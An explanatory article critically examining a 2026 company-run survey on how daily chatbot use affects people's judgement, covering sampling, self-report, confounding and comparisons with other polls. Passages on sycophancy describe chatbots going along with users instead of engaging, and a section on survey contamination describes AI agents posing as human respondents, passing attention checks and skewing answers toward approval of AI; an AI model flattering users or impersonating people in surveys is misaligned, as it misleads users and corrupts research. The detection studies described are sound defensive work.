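# The 2026 Vesela survey on daily AI use and judgement

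## What did the Vesela survey ask, and what did it find?

The Vesela survey is an opinion poll about how everyday use of artificial intelligence affects people's judgement. Gray Sky AI, which makes a conversational AI called Vesela, ran it in September 2026. The respondents were 800 adults in the United States who use an AI chatbot or assistant, such as ChatGPT, at least once a day for personal, non-work reasons. They answered questions about whether their thinking had changed since they started using AI, which decisions they bring to it, and whether they had passed up learning something because a chatbot could do it for them.

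Coverage of the survey has focused on two results. Among people whose AI had challenged them, 76% said their thinking had become sharper, compared with 48% of people whose AI had not. Of those who had handed at least six everyday tasks to AI, 58% said they had skipped learning something, compared with 22% of the lightest users. Being challenged by a chatbot may sharpen people's thinking, and having it do things for them may dull it. But these are causal claims based on what people said about themselves, and they come from a company with a product to sell.

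The worry behind the poll is older than chatbots. People have long used tools such as shopping lists, calculators and GPS to avoid doing mental tasks themselves. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, and much of it is harmless or useful. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) argues that generative AI amplifies the habit because it offers fluent, confident help on demand, so people choose among answers instead of working one out. In its survey of 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities, those who trusted these tools and routinely used them reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking in their coursework. The Vesela poll extends this worry to private life, where there are no teachers or grades and people may be asking AI about a quarrel with a sister or a job offer in another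 city.

### Who ran the survey and who answered it

Chase Chick, a licensed counsellor, founded Gray Sky AI and is its chief executive. The company presents Vesela as a chatbot for guided dialogue rather than direct instructions, according to Lagonsin (2026). Lagonsin's article, *Vesela survey finds daily AI use can sharpen judgement*, is the fullest published account of the results and appeared on ChannelLife, a trade news site for technology resellers. Lagonsin also describes the survey report as the work of the conversational model, which probably means only that the report carries the product's name. It is unclear whether the software contributed to the questions or the analysis.

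Gray Sky AI found its respondents through Pollfish, an online survey platform. People on such platforms have agreed to take surveys, so they are not a random sample of the population, which limits how far the percentages apply to everyone else.

Daily users are also a minority. In *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, Edelman reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, which found that 19% of US adults used AI at least six days a week in August 2026, up from 8% in March. About four in five adults therefore fall outside the group that Gray Sky AI set out to question. If those percentages are right, more than half of the near-daily users in August had picked up the habit since March. Some will have used AI occasionally for years before that, but a fair number of the people Gray Sky AI asked about daily use in September cannot have been using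 it daily for long.

The results reached the press by 19 October, in The Datatech Times' *Vesela survey links AI challenge to sharper user thinking* (2026). According to a disclosure on that page, an AI assistant drafted the text from the company's announcement, and the editorial director, Mark Walker, then fact-checked, edited and approved it. Lagonsin's article followed on 26 November and quotes nobody outside the company. So far, the public knows about the survey only through secondhand reports of Gray Sky AI's own account.

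### The published figures

Lagonsin gives nine percentages, and they do not all describe the same people.

| What people said | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Their thinking had become sharper since they started using AI | 76% | Those whose AI had challenged them or asked a question that made them reconsider something |
| The same | 48% | Those whose AI had not challenged them |
| They had skipped learning something because AI could do it | 58% | Those who had handed AI six or more everyday tasks |
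| The same | 22% | The "lightest users" |
| They bring AI into personal decisions, for example over a job offer, moving house or trouble with someone close to them | 70% | All respondents |
| They had used AI for something involving another person in their life | 73% | All respondents |
| On personal matters where AI was no help to them, it had gone along with them and failed to engage | 53% | Apparently all respondents |
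| They want AI to help them work through a decision without telling them what to do | 63% | All respondents |
| They would want a teenager in their life to use an AI that gives quick answers | 19% | All respondents |

All nine are self-reports, meaning what people say about themselves. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Gray Sky AI tested anyone's reasoning or looked at anyone's chat history. Other researchers in this field also rely on self-reports, and some say so prominently. When a team from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about AI and critical thinking, they put the words "Self-Reported Reductions in Cognitive Effort" in the subtitle of their paper, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They also collected 936 examples of AI use from those workers, which ties the answers to particular tasks. The Vesela respondents, as far as the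 coverage shows, assessed their thinking in general.

In that verdict, people said their thinking had become sharper since they started using AI. They were comparing themselves with their memory of how they used to think, and "since" leaves open whether AI contributed to the change. Elsewhere in the same article, Lagonsin describes the topic as whether users felt AI had sharpened their judgement, which is a stronger claim. Only the questionnaire would show which question people answered.

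"Challenged" is also a broad category. It covers a chatbot that flatly told its user a plan was bad, as well as one that asked a single mild question, if the question made the person reconsider. Including reconsideration in the definition builds in a little of the result, because someone who remembers reconsidering has already credited the AI with influencing their thinking. Nearly half of the people whose AI had never challenged them also said they had become sharper, so people can feel sharper without being challenged by the AI.

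The figures on skipped learning use the number of everyday tasks people had handed over as a rough measure of cognitive offloading. Lagonsin does not say which tasks counted or how few a person had to hand over to be among the "lightest users", which could mean none, one or two. The published results leave out respondents between the lightest group and the group with six or more tasks, so they don't show whether skipped learning rises steadily with the number of tasks or jumps at some point. It is also unclear what people had skipped, since someone who never learned to reformat a spreadsheet and someone who gave up on learning Spanish would both answer yes.

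The two large figures on personal matters, 70% and 73%, overlap heavily. Together they add up to 143%, so at least 43% of respondents must have said yes to both, although Lagonsin introduces the 73% as "another" group. The 73% figure is also the broader category, since help that involves another person in one's life could mean anything from wording a birthday message to advice on whether to leave a marriage.

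The 53% figure concerns what AI researchers call sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Respondents were describing occasions when AI had been no help, and 53% said it had gone along with them when they wanted it to engage. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots agree with users. Anyone who had always found AI helpful would have had nothing to describe, so the percentage may be based on fewer than 800 people. The figure also leaves out sycophancy that pleased the user, since it counts only people who noticed the agreement and complained about it.

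The last two figures measure preferences. Lagonsin reads the 19% as a sign that people prefer tools that demand more active thought, which may be right, depending on what else respondents could choose. The other 81% might have wanted a teenager to use an AI that asks questions back or no AI at all, or had no opinion.

### The headline and the data

According to the headline of the November article, daily AI use sharpens judgement, and according to the summary beneath it, frequent users were more likely to say AI had sharpened their thinking. To support that comparison, Gray Sky AI would have needed to ask the same question of people who use AI less often or not at all. But all 800 respondents were daily users, and no published figure compares people who use AI often with people who seldom use it. Daily use therefore cannot explain any difference among the respondents.

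The gap between 76% and 48% is between challenged and unchallenged users. It doesn't compare heavy users with light ones, since some challenged users may open a chatbot once a day and some unchallenged users thirty times. The closest published measure of heavy use is the number of tasks people had handed over. Those who had handed over more reported more skipped learning, which doesn't favour frequent use. The phrase "lightest users" belongs to this second comparison and may have been applied to the first by mistake in the headline.

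The October headline fits the data better. The Datatech Times linked sharper thinking to challenge from the AI and did not mention frequency. However, its one-line summary gives the 76% without the 48%, the comparison that makes the number interesting.

Saying that AI use "can sharpen" judgement is also a causal claim, but the survey found an association. Two things are associated when people who report one report the other more often than expected by chance. One causes the other when changing the first would change the second. Daily users whose AI challenged them may think more sharply because of it, or they may be reflective people who ask for criticism and were already sharp. The survey results would be the same in either case.

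Researchers separate the two with a randomised experiment, which assigns people to groups by chance. The makers of Ello, another chatbot meant to question its users' thought patterns and not merely agree, announced a randomised controlled clinical trial in an interview published as heise online's *AI Chatbot*. The trial would also use a validated questionnaire to check whether people came to feel dependent on Ello. Gray Sky AI has announced no comparable trial for Vesela in the coverage of its survey.

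### How Gray Sky AI reads its results

In its report, the company argues that whether AI does people's thinking for them or gets them to do more of it themselves matters, as well as how often they use it. Chick told the press that if something solves a person's problems for long enough, their ability to solve problems "atrophies like an unused muscle", and that there is no replacement for repetition. Chick hopes people will come away from conversations with AI trusting their own thinking more.

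Both halves of this view had already appeared outside Gray Sky AI. The muscle comparison was in the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon paper, as Al-Sibai (2025) reported in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*. The researchers drew on an old observation that when a machine takes over the routine cases and leaves the exceptions to a person, the person loses the practice the routine cases provided, so their "cognitive musculature" is out of condition when an exception arises. Lev Tankelevitch of Microsoft Research, a co-author of the paper, anticipated the other half of Chick's view in an emailed statement to Fortune (2025), writing that AI works best as a thought partner and that when it challenges people "it drives better decisions and stronger outcomes".

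The 58% in the Vesela survey who had skipped learning something were describing abilities they never acquired. No published figure from the survey concerns an ability that someone had and then lost, as a muscle loses strength when it atrophies. Both would be harms of offloading, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Experiments are needed to find out whether unused mental skills waste away.

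Gray Sky AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It offers guided dialogue, and the published findings favour that approach: people feel sharper when AI challenges them, they complain when it merely goes along with them, they want help with decisions but no orders, and few would want a teenager to use AI that gives quick answers. The company chose which questions to ask and which answers to announce. A firm that sold quick answers might have asked how many hours a week its users save, and got equally favourable percentages. Gray Sky AI's commercial interest doesn't make the figures false, and Microsoft sells AI assistants too.

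### What Gray Sky AI has not made public

As of early December 2026, Gray Sky AI does not appear to have put the questionnaire, data tables or full report online. Searches turn up only press coverage.

For comparison, Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults about AI in February and published the questions, the percentages for each answer and the methodology with its report. It gives the number of respondents for questions that only some people got. For instance, a question about thermostats that use AI went to the 4,680 respondents who had a thermostat at home. Pew also notes where it randomised the order of items for each respondent.

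The order of questions could matter a good deal in the Vesela survey. If people were asked to recall a time when AI made them reconsider something, and then whether their thinking was sharper, the first question may have influenced their answer to the second. This would be less of a concern if the questions were in reverse order or far apart.

Without the group sizes, nobody outside the company knows how many of the 800 respondents had an AI that challenged them, and there is no published figure for the overall share of daily users who say their thinking has become sharper. That share must lie between 48% and 76%. It would be 55% if a quarter of the respondents were in the challenged group, and 69% if three quarters were. The group sizes also determine how much of each difference could be due to chance, since a percentage from 60 people varies far more than one from 600.

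The remaining unknown is whether Gray Sky AI weighted its results. Pollsters usually adjust their results so that groups overrepresented in the sample, such as young men, count for no more than their share of the population. The census provides those shares for a survey of all adults, but there is no census of people who use a chatbot every day for personal reasons, so a pollster has to estimate the makeup of that population before weighting. Gray Sky AI may have done this, or it may have reported the raw answers of the first 800 daily users to respond.

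## What can the survey's numbers show, and what can they not?

Weighting corrects a sample only for traits the pollster has measured, such as age or sex. It doesn't account for people the survey never reached, so how representative the sample is depends a good deal on how Pollfish found its 800 daily users.

### How Pollfish finds people

Some people who answer Pollfish surveys belong to online communities run by the company Prodege. Members earn points for taking surveys and for other activities, and exchange them for gift cards, discounts or donations to charity. The rest come from a network of hundreds of apps and websites, where people playing a game or reading a blog can answer a survey in return for an in-game bonus or premium content.

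The network is the older part. In an earlier description of its method, Pollfish contrasted the network with online panels, where, it said, people sign up as professional survey takers and rush from one survey to the next. The Prodege communities look rather like those panels, although the company now argues that community members do enough besides surveys to reduce the bias.

Pollfish called its in-app approach "random device engagement", and Rothschild and Konitzer, in *Organic Random Device Engagement For Better Survey Research*, describe it as a way to "engage random people where they are". These people are random in the everyday sense that they happened to be using an app. In a statistical random sample, the pollster picks people by lottery from a list that covers the population, so everyone on it has a known chance of selection. Pollsters can do this with home addresses or mobile numbers,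 but Pew Research Center points out that nobody has a master list of internet users. Online polls that skip the lottery rely on volunteers, who make up an opt-in sample. Pollsters don't know the chance that any given person ends up in such a sample, and Gallup notes that they need that number for weighting.

Epoch AI runs its polls on AI use with Ipsos, which recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random and then surveys those people online. Epoch AI (2026) says this reduces self-selection, the tendency of people with a particular interest or motive to put themselves forward. Recruiting this way is slow and expensive, so a company that wants 800 daily chatbot users quickly will usually choose something like Pollfish.

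Gray Sky AI also had to separate daily users from everyone else. The simplest way is to ask people how often they use AI and admit those who say they use it daily, but the coverage doesn't describe the screening question. If people could guess which answer would get them into the survey and earn them the reward, some will have given it even though it was false. Even a few false answers matter when daily users are a minority. Suppose that one adult in five uses AI every day for personal reasons, and that 5% of the others claim to. Out of 1,000 people, the survey would admit 200 real daily users and 40 of the other 800, so one respondent in six would not belong in it.

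### Careless, false and AI-generated answers

Pollfish says it removes bots, people who enter twice, and people who rush through a survey or give the same answer to every question. It also asks questions to check whether respondents are paying attention. These checks are better at catching careless respondents than dishonest ones, since someone who exaggerated their AI use on the first screen could answer the rest carefully.

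Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews from 2019 for respondents whose answers were not genuine. It classed 4% to 6% of respondents as bogus on three opt-in panels, 7% on a crowdsourcing site that pays people for small tasks, and 1% on two panels recruited from random addresses. The report masked the companies' names, so readers cannot tell whether Pollfish was one of them. At rates of 4% to 7%, a sample of 800 would contain between 32 and 56 bogus respondents.

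Those interviews took place before chatbots could fill in a questionnaire. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that took surveys by itself and gave answers as coherent as a person's. It passed attention checks and tests meant to expose AI. Attention checks are a weak defence against such agents. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed them to catch people who misread instructions or stopped concentrating, whereas language models read instructions very well.

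Westwood had shown what an AI agent could do, but not how many were answering surveys. Westwood and a colleague then audited one platform using typing speed and pasting, and described the contamination as "real and substantial". The broadest check so far is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person so that they could discard the tests humans often fail. The five that worked best included one that analysed typing rhythm and one that put instructions in transparent text, which an AI agent reads and a person doesn't see. On seven survey platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% among the people tested in person.

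Pollfish was not one of the seven, and the range is too wide to guess where it falls. Some of the flagged respondents may have been people who pasted in text or looked things up. Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys, and those who failed the tests were considerably more approving than those who passed. This raised the Mechanical Turk sample's average well above the in-person group's, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses. So AI-generated answers can bias a result instead of cancelling out as noise, and in this case they biased it towards approval of AI.

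People can also take a survey themselves but get a chatbot to help with the answers, which Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants recruited through Prolific tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. The published Vesela percentages are probably less affected than essay answers would be, because tapping one of four options is easier than consulting a chatbot. But Gray Sky AI was surveying people who use a chatbot every day, and they may be more likely than others to use one for a survey.

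Epoch AI and Ipsos include a nonexistent service in their lists of AI services, and Ipsos removes anyone who claims to use it, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). The same check would have suited the Vesela survey, because people had to say they used AI to take part.

### How many daily users are there?

Even an excellent sample has to represent some population, and pollsters disagree about how many people use AI daily. In March 2026, Edelman found that 8% of US adults use AI at least six days a week. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that about a quarter use chatbots daily. The polls were only two weeks apart, so a fall in use can't explain the difference.

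The most likely explanation is the wording of the questions. In March, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 people and asked the 1,032 who had used AI how many days they had used it in the past week. Only 16% said six or seven, 49% said two to five and 34% said one. Since AI users made up about half of the sample, the 16% amounts to 8% of adults. Respondents to the February survey instead reported how often they use chatbots, and "about once a day" was one of the options. Counting the days in a particular week is a stricter test than describing a habit, because someone who opens ChatGPT on most days may well call that daily.

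The Vesela survey defines daily use as at least once a day for personal reasons, which describes a habit. The closest match is a November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults by the research organisation NORC, which asked about personal use separately from work. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 21% said they used AI daily for personal activities, up from 15% in April. If the Pollfish respondents were describing a habit rather than counting days, quite a few of Gray Sky AI's daily users would report fewer than six days of use in a week when asked to count.

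Daily users also differ in how much they use AI. The 24% in the February survey consists of 8% of adults who use chatbots about once a day, 12% who use them several times a day and 4% who use them "almost constantly". Daily users are also fairly young. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts the daily share at 31% among people aged 18 to 29, 34% among those aged 30 to 49, 19% among those aged 50 to 64 and 7% among those aged 65 and over. Gray Sky AI could have used figures like these as weighting targets, but the group is growing so quickly that they would have stayed accurate for a few months at most. The Epoch AI poll, which recorded that growth, has also changed. From October, its answer options stop at "5 or more days", so later waves can't extend the six-day figures.

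### How much could be chance?

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the 800 were a random sample of daily users. Their answers would still differ somewhat from those of all daily users, through the luck of the draw. Pollsters express this as a margin of error, which for a percentage is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of people asked. The 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to cover the true figure in 95 out of 100 such samples. With 800 people and a share of 50%, where the margin is widest, p × (1 − p) / n is 0.25 / 800, or about 0.00031. Its square root is 0.0177, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Weighting usually widens the margin, because some people's answers then count for more than others'. If it left 800 respondents with the statistical value of 500, the margin would be 4.4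 points.

The gap between 76% and 48% has a larger margin because chance affects both percentages. To calculate it, one works out p × (1 − p) / n for each group, adds the two results, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96. Gray Sky AI has not published the group sizes, but a few trial sizes are enough to judge the gap. With 400 challenged users and 400 unchallenged ones, the margin on the 28-point gap is about 6 points. With 700 and 100, it is about 10. The margin would reach 28 points only if the smaller group had about a dozen people.

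Chance is therefore a poor explanation, even if Gray Sky AI looked through many comparisons and announced the most striking. When two groups don't differ, the measured gap between them will exceed its margin by luck about one time in twenty, but it will hardly ever be three or four times the margin. The gap in skipped learning, 58% against 22%, is also unlikely to be due to chance. Even with only 50 people at each end, the margin on those 36 points would be about 18.

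The margin of error formula assumes a random sample, which Pollfish didn't draw. For an opt-in sample, the formula gives at best a rough idea of how much the results would vary if Gray Sky AI repeated the survey on the same platform in the same way. It can't measure how much the people on Pollfish differ from other daily AI users. A sample of 80,000 would cut the margin to about a third of a percentage point but wouldn't reduce that difference.

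Gray Sky AI has not released the survey's most basic number, the share of all 800 respondents who said their thinking had become sharper. It could be anywhere from 48% to 76%, a range of 28 points, compared with the roughly seven points of uncertainty that random sampling would leave. The company could remove this larger uncertainty by publishing the figure.

### Did being challenged make people sharper?

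The gap is too large to be due to chance, so being challenged is linked in some way to reporting sharper thinking. Gray Sky AI prefers the explanation that being challenged sharpens people's thinking, but several other explanations fit the same numbers.

Sharper thinking could also lead people to seek out challenges. Someone who has become a sharper thinker, perhaps through a demanding new job, may start asking a chatbot to find the holes in a plan. This person would report both being challenged and thinking more sharply, even though the sharper thinking came first. Gray Sky AI apparently asked everything in a single questionnaire, so its data can't show which came first. Surveying the same people again some months later would have helped. If being challenged improves thinking, people who were challenged between the two rounds should report more improvement in the second round than people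 who started at the same level and weren't challenged.

How long and how much people have used AI could also produce the gap. As far as the coverage shows, respondents counted as challenged if it had ever happened, and that becomes more likely the longer someone uses AI. If one conversation in a hundred contains a challenge, about 26% of people will have met one after 30 conversations, and 95% after 300. Long-time users have also had more time for their thinking to change, or to come to believe it has. Many people in this population started using AI daily only this year, so it will include many new users and many experienced ones. A third factor that influences two things, and so makes them go together without either causing the other, is called a confounder.

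Enthusiasm about AI could also explain why people who have been challenged by it are more likely to report sharper thinking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of the 800 respondents are enthusiasts. They have long, searching conversations with AI, and 80% of them report that it has challenged them. They also think well of what AI has done for them, and 91% report sharper thinking. Among the other half, 30% report a challenge and 36% report sharper thinking. Being challenged has no effect in this example, because within each half, people are just as likely to report sharper thinking with a challenge as without one.

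| Invented example | Enthusiasts | Everyone else | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged by AI | 320 | 120 | 440 |
| Of these, report sharper thinking | 291 (91%) | 43 (36%) | 334 (76%) |
| Not challenged by AI | 80 | 280 | 360 |
| Of these, report sharper thinking | 73 (91%) | 101 (36%) | 174 (48%) |

The last column reproduces the published result exactly, 76% versus 48%. Enthusiasts make up 73% of the challenged group and 22% of the unchallenged group, so comparing the two groups mostly means comparing enthusiasts with other people.

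The example needs enthusiasm to be a strong confounder, though. The 28-point gap is the difference in the share of enthusiasts between people who did and didn't report a challenge (about 50 points), multiplied by the difference in how often enthusiasts and others report sharper thinking (55 points). For enthusiasm to explain the whole gap, each of those differences would have to be at least 28 points. If 60% of enthusiasts and 40% of the others reported a challenge, and 75% and 50% reported sharper thinking, enthusiasm would create a gap of only 5 points.

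Real daily users differ in their enthusiasm for AI, but how much this influences their answers is unknown. In the NORC poll, 66% of those who used AI daily in their personal lives expected it to make society better over the next 20 years, and 31% expected it to make society worse. These two groups might describe AI's effect on their minds differently. It is also unknown whether chatbots challenge one group more than the other, and the NORC figures for daily users come from only about 230 people. Across the whole public, trust rises with use, with 80% of daily users having at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 56% of occasional users. If the heaviest daily users are also the most trusting, then enthusiasm, length of use and frequency of use would all push the gap in the same direction.

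Gray Sky AI could have tested this with one extra question, asking respondents what they thought of AI in general, and then compared challenged and unchallenged users within each camp. In the invented example, the gap would vanish, with both groups at 91% in one camp and 36% in the other. If a 20-point gap had remained in both camps, enthusiasm would be a much weaker objection. The company may have data for a similar comparison, since pollsters routinely record at least age and sex.

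Confounding could also make the effect of a challenge look smaller than it is. Chatbots may challenge people most when their plans are poor, and people who often make poor plans may be slow to feel any sharper. I put less weight on this possibility than on enthusiasm, because it is easy to see how enthusiasm could affect both answers, but the published figures don't rule it out.

Some of the gap may come from how people answer surveys. Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever they are asked. If 10% of the respondents said yes to everything, and the other 90% split evenly on both questions with no link between their two answers, 59% of challenged users would report sharper thinking, against 50% of unchallenged ones. That 9-point difference would account for a third of the published gap and have nothing to do with AI. Careless respondents who tap the first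 answer on every screen would have the same effect if the first answer was yes, and so would AI agents that tended to answer in AI's favour.

The order of the questions may have added to the gap, since people like to be consistent with what they have just said. Gray Sky AI could have measured this effect by asking half the respondents the two questions in the opposite order. A similar gap in both halves would have shown that the order made little difference.

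### Why heavier users report more skipped learning

People who hand more tasks to AI have more occasions to skip learning how to do something. This alone could produce the gap between 58% and 22%, even if handing over tasks makes nobody less willing to learn. Suppose everyone has the same 11.7% chance of skipping the learning each time they hand over a task. Someone who has handed over two tasks then has a 22% chance of having skipped learning something at least once, and someone who has handed over seven has a 58% chance. These match the published figures, though the heavier user is no less willing to learn than the lighter one.

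How well the example fits depends on what "lightest users" means. If they had handed one task each to AI, the same reasoning would predict that about 77% of people with six tasks had skipped learning something. The published 58% would then mean heavier users skip learning less often per task. If the lightest users had handed over nothing, it is odd that 22% of them had skipped learning something because AI could do it.

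The two questions overlap. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a formula they don't know how to write hands over the task and skips learning how to do it in the same act. This makes a causal link more plausible than it is for sharper thinking, but also less interesting. Using AI reduced the person's learning only if they would otherwise have learned to write the formula, and they might instead have asked a colleague, paid someone or done without it.

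Other differences between the groups may contribute. People who dislike learning new procedures have a reason to hand over more tasks, which is reverse causation again. People with a new baby or a new business face more unfamiliar tasks and have less time to master them. If respondents ticked their tasks on a list, yes-saying could matter even more here than in the first comparison, because anyone who ticks every box falls into the group with six or more tasks and probably also ticks the box for skipped learning.

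Enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain this gap so easily. Enthusiasts who wanted to make AI look good would have some reason to play down skipped learning, yet the people who rely on AI most admitted to it most. They may have seen nothing wrong with it, but otherwise they were reporting something unflattering about a habit they had chosen.

### What the survey documents

Some claims can be tested without a random sample, such as the claim that all daily users feel their thinking getting worse. If each respondent was either challenged or not, at least 48% of the 800, or 384 people, said their thinking had become sharper since they started using AI. Even with a generous allowance for bogus answers, that leaves hundreds of people who contradict the claim, whether or not their thinking has actually improved.

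The survey also found that daily users who remember a chatbot making them reconsider something describe their own thinking more favourably than those who don't, by a margin too large for chance to explain. This would help predict what another daily user on Pollfish would say, even if the challenge itself had no effect. It also modestly supports Gray Sky AI's view that challenge sharpens people. The survey could have found that challenged users felt duller than the rest, or no different, which would have made that view harder to defend.

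## Do other surveys of AI users find the same?

Other surveys largely find the same. Far more AI users say AI has improved their thinking than say it has made it worse, and many also admit to laziness or dependence. But none of these surveys appears to have compared people whose chatbot challenged them with people whose chatbot didn't, so the gap between 76% and 48% rests on the Vesela survey alone.

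### How many users say their thinking has improved?

The closest match to the Vesela question comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,505 US adults from 14 to 18 May 2026, of whom 1,163 used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports how these users thought AI had affected eight of their traits.

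| Trait | AI improved it | AI worsened it | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to learn new skills | 52% | 5% | 43% |
| Written communication | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| Creativity | 45% | 8% | 47% |
| Critical thinking | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Decision-making | 39% | 6% | 55% |
| Self-confidence | 37% | 7% | 56% |
| Leadership | 24% | 5% | 71% |
| Social skills | 18% | 9% | 73% |

About five times as many Elon respondents reported a positive effect on their critical thinking as a negative one. Even so, the 42% who reported a positive effect is below 48%, the lowest overall share of people with sharper thinking that the published Vesela figures allow. One likely reason is that the Elon survey included occasional users, and someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week has little reason to think it has changed how they think. Elon's respondents also judged only the effects of AI, whereas the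 reported Vesela wording includes improvements with other causes.

The Elon centre doesn't sell a chatbot, and the title of its report is unflattering to AI. That makes it harder to attribute the favourable answers in the Vesela survey to Gray Sky AI's commercial interest. However, both surveys could be unreliable because people are poor judges of their own minds.

For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic asked users of its chatbot Claude about skills instead of thinking in general. In March 2026, 2,192 users filled in a questionnaire, and the company compared their answers with records of how they used Claude. An AI system also interviewed participants. Of the 535 people whose interviews covered their skills, 80% described at least one skill that they had improved or newly acquired, according to 虎嗅's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a summary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

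The 80% is much higher than Elon's 42% for critical thinking, but it includes anyone who reported getting better at even one skill. The gains also depended on having AI at hand in 69% of the descriptions of new skills and 39% of the descriptions of improved ones. Someone who can build an app only with Claude's help can do something new, but may not have learned anything new about programming.

### Laziness, dependence and lost skills

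The Elon users were less positive about their own habits. Just over half (51%) felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts when they used chatbots, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers "rather than thinking for themselves". The same share sometimes felt they were cheating, and 22% had felt manipulated.

These answers resemble the Vesela figures on skipped learning, but feeling lazy is not the same as skipping learning. Someone can feel lazy about having AI write an email they could easily have written, or skip learning to fix a bicycle without feeling guilty. In the Elon survey, 77% of users also turn to chatbots for informal study of their own choosing, but the same person may well use AI to learn about Roman history and to avoid learning about tax.

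Unlike the Vesela survey, Anthropic's interviews include accounts of skills that people felt they were losing. About 15% of the 535 people described at least one, and 29% described a skill they had handed over to AI. The declining skills included coding, writing, independent thinking, close reading and memory. The examples of writing code line by line are the most informative because people's accounts differed so much. Of 125 descriptions, 31% presented it as newly gained, 32% as handed to AI and 17% as in decline. Anthropic guesses that this depends on where people start. Beginners get into programming with AI's help, while people who could already program stop practising. If that is right, a survey that asks only whether AI has improved people's skills will get different answers from novices and experts, even if they use the same AI.

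Two widely reported studies from 2025 found less critical thinking among people who rely on AI. The first, led by Hao-Ping Lee, was a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey of 319 knowledge workers. Workers gave examples of their AI use and said, for each one, whether they had thought critically about the task and how much effort that thinking took compared with doing the task without AI. Those more confident that AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

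Reports of this study often present a finding about effort as one about ability. Rogelberg, in *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*, writes that the study associated heavy reliance on AI with diminished critical thinking skills. But the workers described how hard they thought about particular tasks, and nobody tested what they could do when they tried. Spending less effort on proofreading a routine email may be sensible. Rogelberg quotes the researchers' worry that the habit "can lead to significant negative outcomes in high-stakes contexts", such as drafting legal documents. That worry is reasonable, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether people who are careless with emails become careless with contracts.

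The second study, by Michael Gerlich, appeared in the journal *Societies*. *A 2025 study of over 600 people found a correlation* (James, 2026) reports that the people who relied most on AI tools tended to score lowest on critical thinking, with the steepest gap among the young. Gerlich attributed this to cognitive offloading. His finding fits Chick's muscle comparison better than anything in the Vesela survey does. His study also scored respondents on a scale, whereas the Vesela and Elon surveys had them judge whether AI had changed them, so respondents' opinions of AI had less influence on his result.

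But the scores drew partly on people's own accounts of how they think, and age is an obvious confounder. Young people use AI more, and they may score lower on critical thinking for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having fewer years of education and work. Gerlich also found that better-educated people scored higher regardless of how much they used AI. Weak critical thinking could also lead people to use AI more, rather than the reverse.

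### Young people and other people

Young adults are even more pessimistic when asked about people in general. A team led by researchers at the Wharton business school surveyed nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28 with the polling firm Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation. The survey ended in October 2025. According to Rogelberg, 79% believed AI makes people lazier and 62% were concerned that it makes people less smart. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who led the research, described the attitude as "deep ambivalence", since young people's use of AI keeps growing. He guesses that this is because they prefer immediate rewards to delayed ones.

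The gap between Wharton's 79% and Elon's 51% doesn't show that young people are lazier with AI, because the Wharton respondents were judging people in general and the Elon respondents were judging themselves. A similar contrast appears within the Elon survey, where 8% of users said AI had worsened their own critical thinking, while 55% of all adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. Media researchers call this the third-person effect, the tendency to expect others to be more swayed by a medium than oneself. The effect probably doesn't account for all of the gap between the two Elon figures, since the first question was about the past and the second about the future. The Vesela question about teenagers also needs careful interpretation, because the 19% who would want a teenager to use a quick-answer AI were judging what suits somebody else.

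Young people also report more harm to themselves. In Anthropic's interviews, 25% of those aged 18 to 24 mentioned a skill that had declined, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. Fewer of the younger group were positive about AI, 75% compared with 89% of those aged 55 and over. Gray Sky AI has not published the ages of its respondents or broken its results down by age. If young people were overrepresented among those who had handed over six or more tasks, age would account for part of the gap in skipped learning.

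Young people who use AI heavily don't necessarily like it. Hale (2026), in *'Gen Z uses AI the way their grandparents smoked'*, reports a survey in which students said they felt pressured to use AI, and many would ban it if they could. A student who uses a chatbot every day because everyone else in the class does would count as a daily user without being an enthusiast. These findings suggest that some daily users are reluctant, which complicates the idea that enthusiasm produced the gap in the Vesela survey. They also make the idea easier to test, since researchers can compare daily users who like AI with those who don't.

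### A small fall in how capable people felt

All the results so far depend on people comparing themselves with the past or describing the present. Anthropic also asked its participants the same questions again in September. This measures change better, because nobody has to remember how they felt in March.

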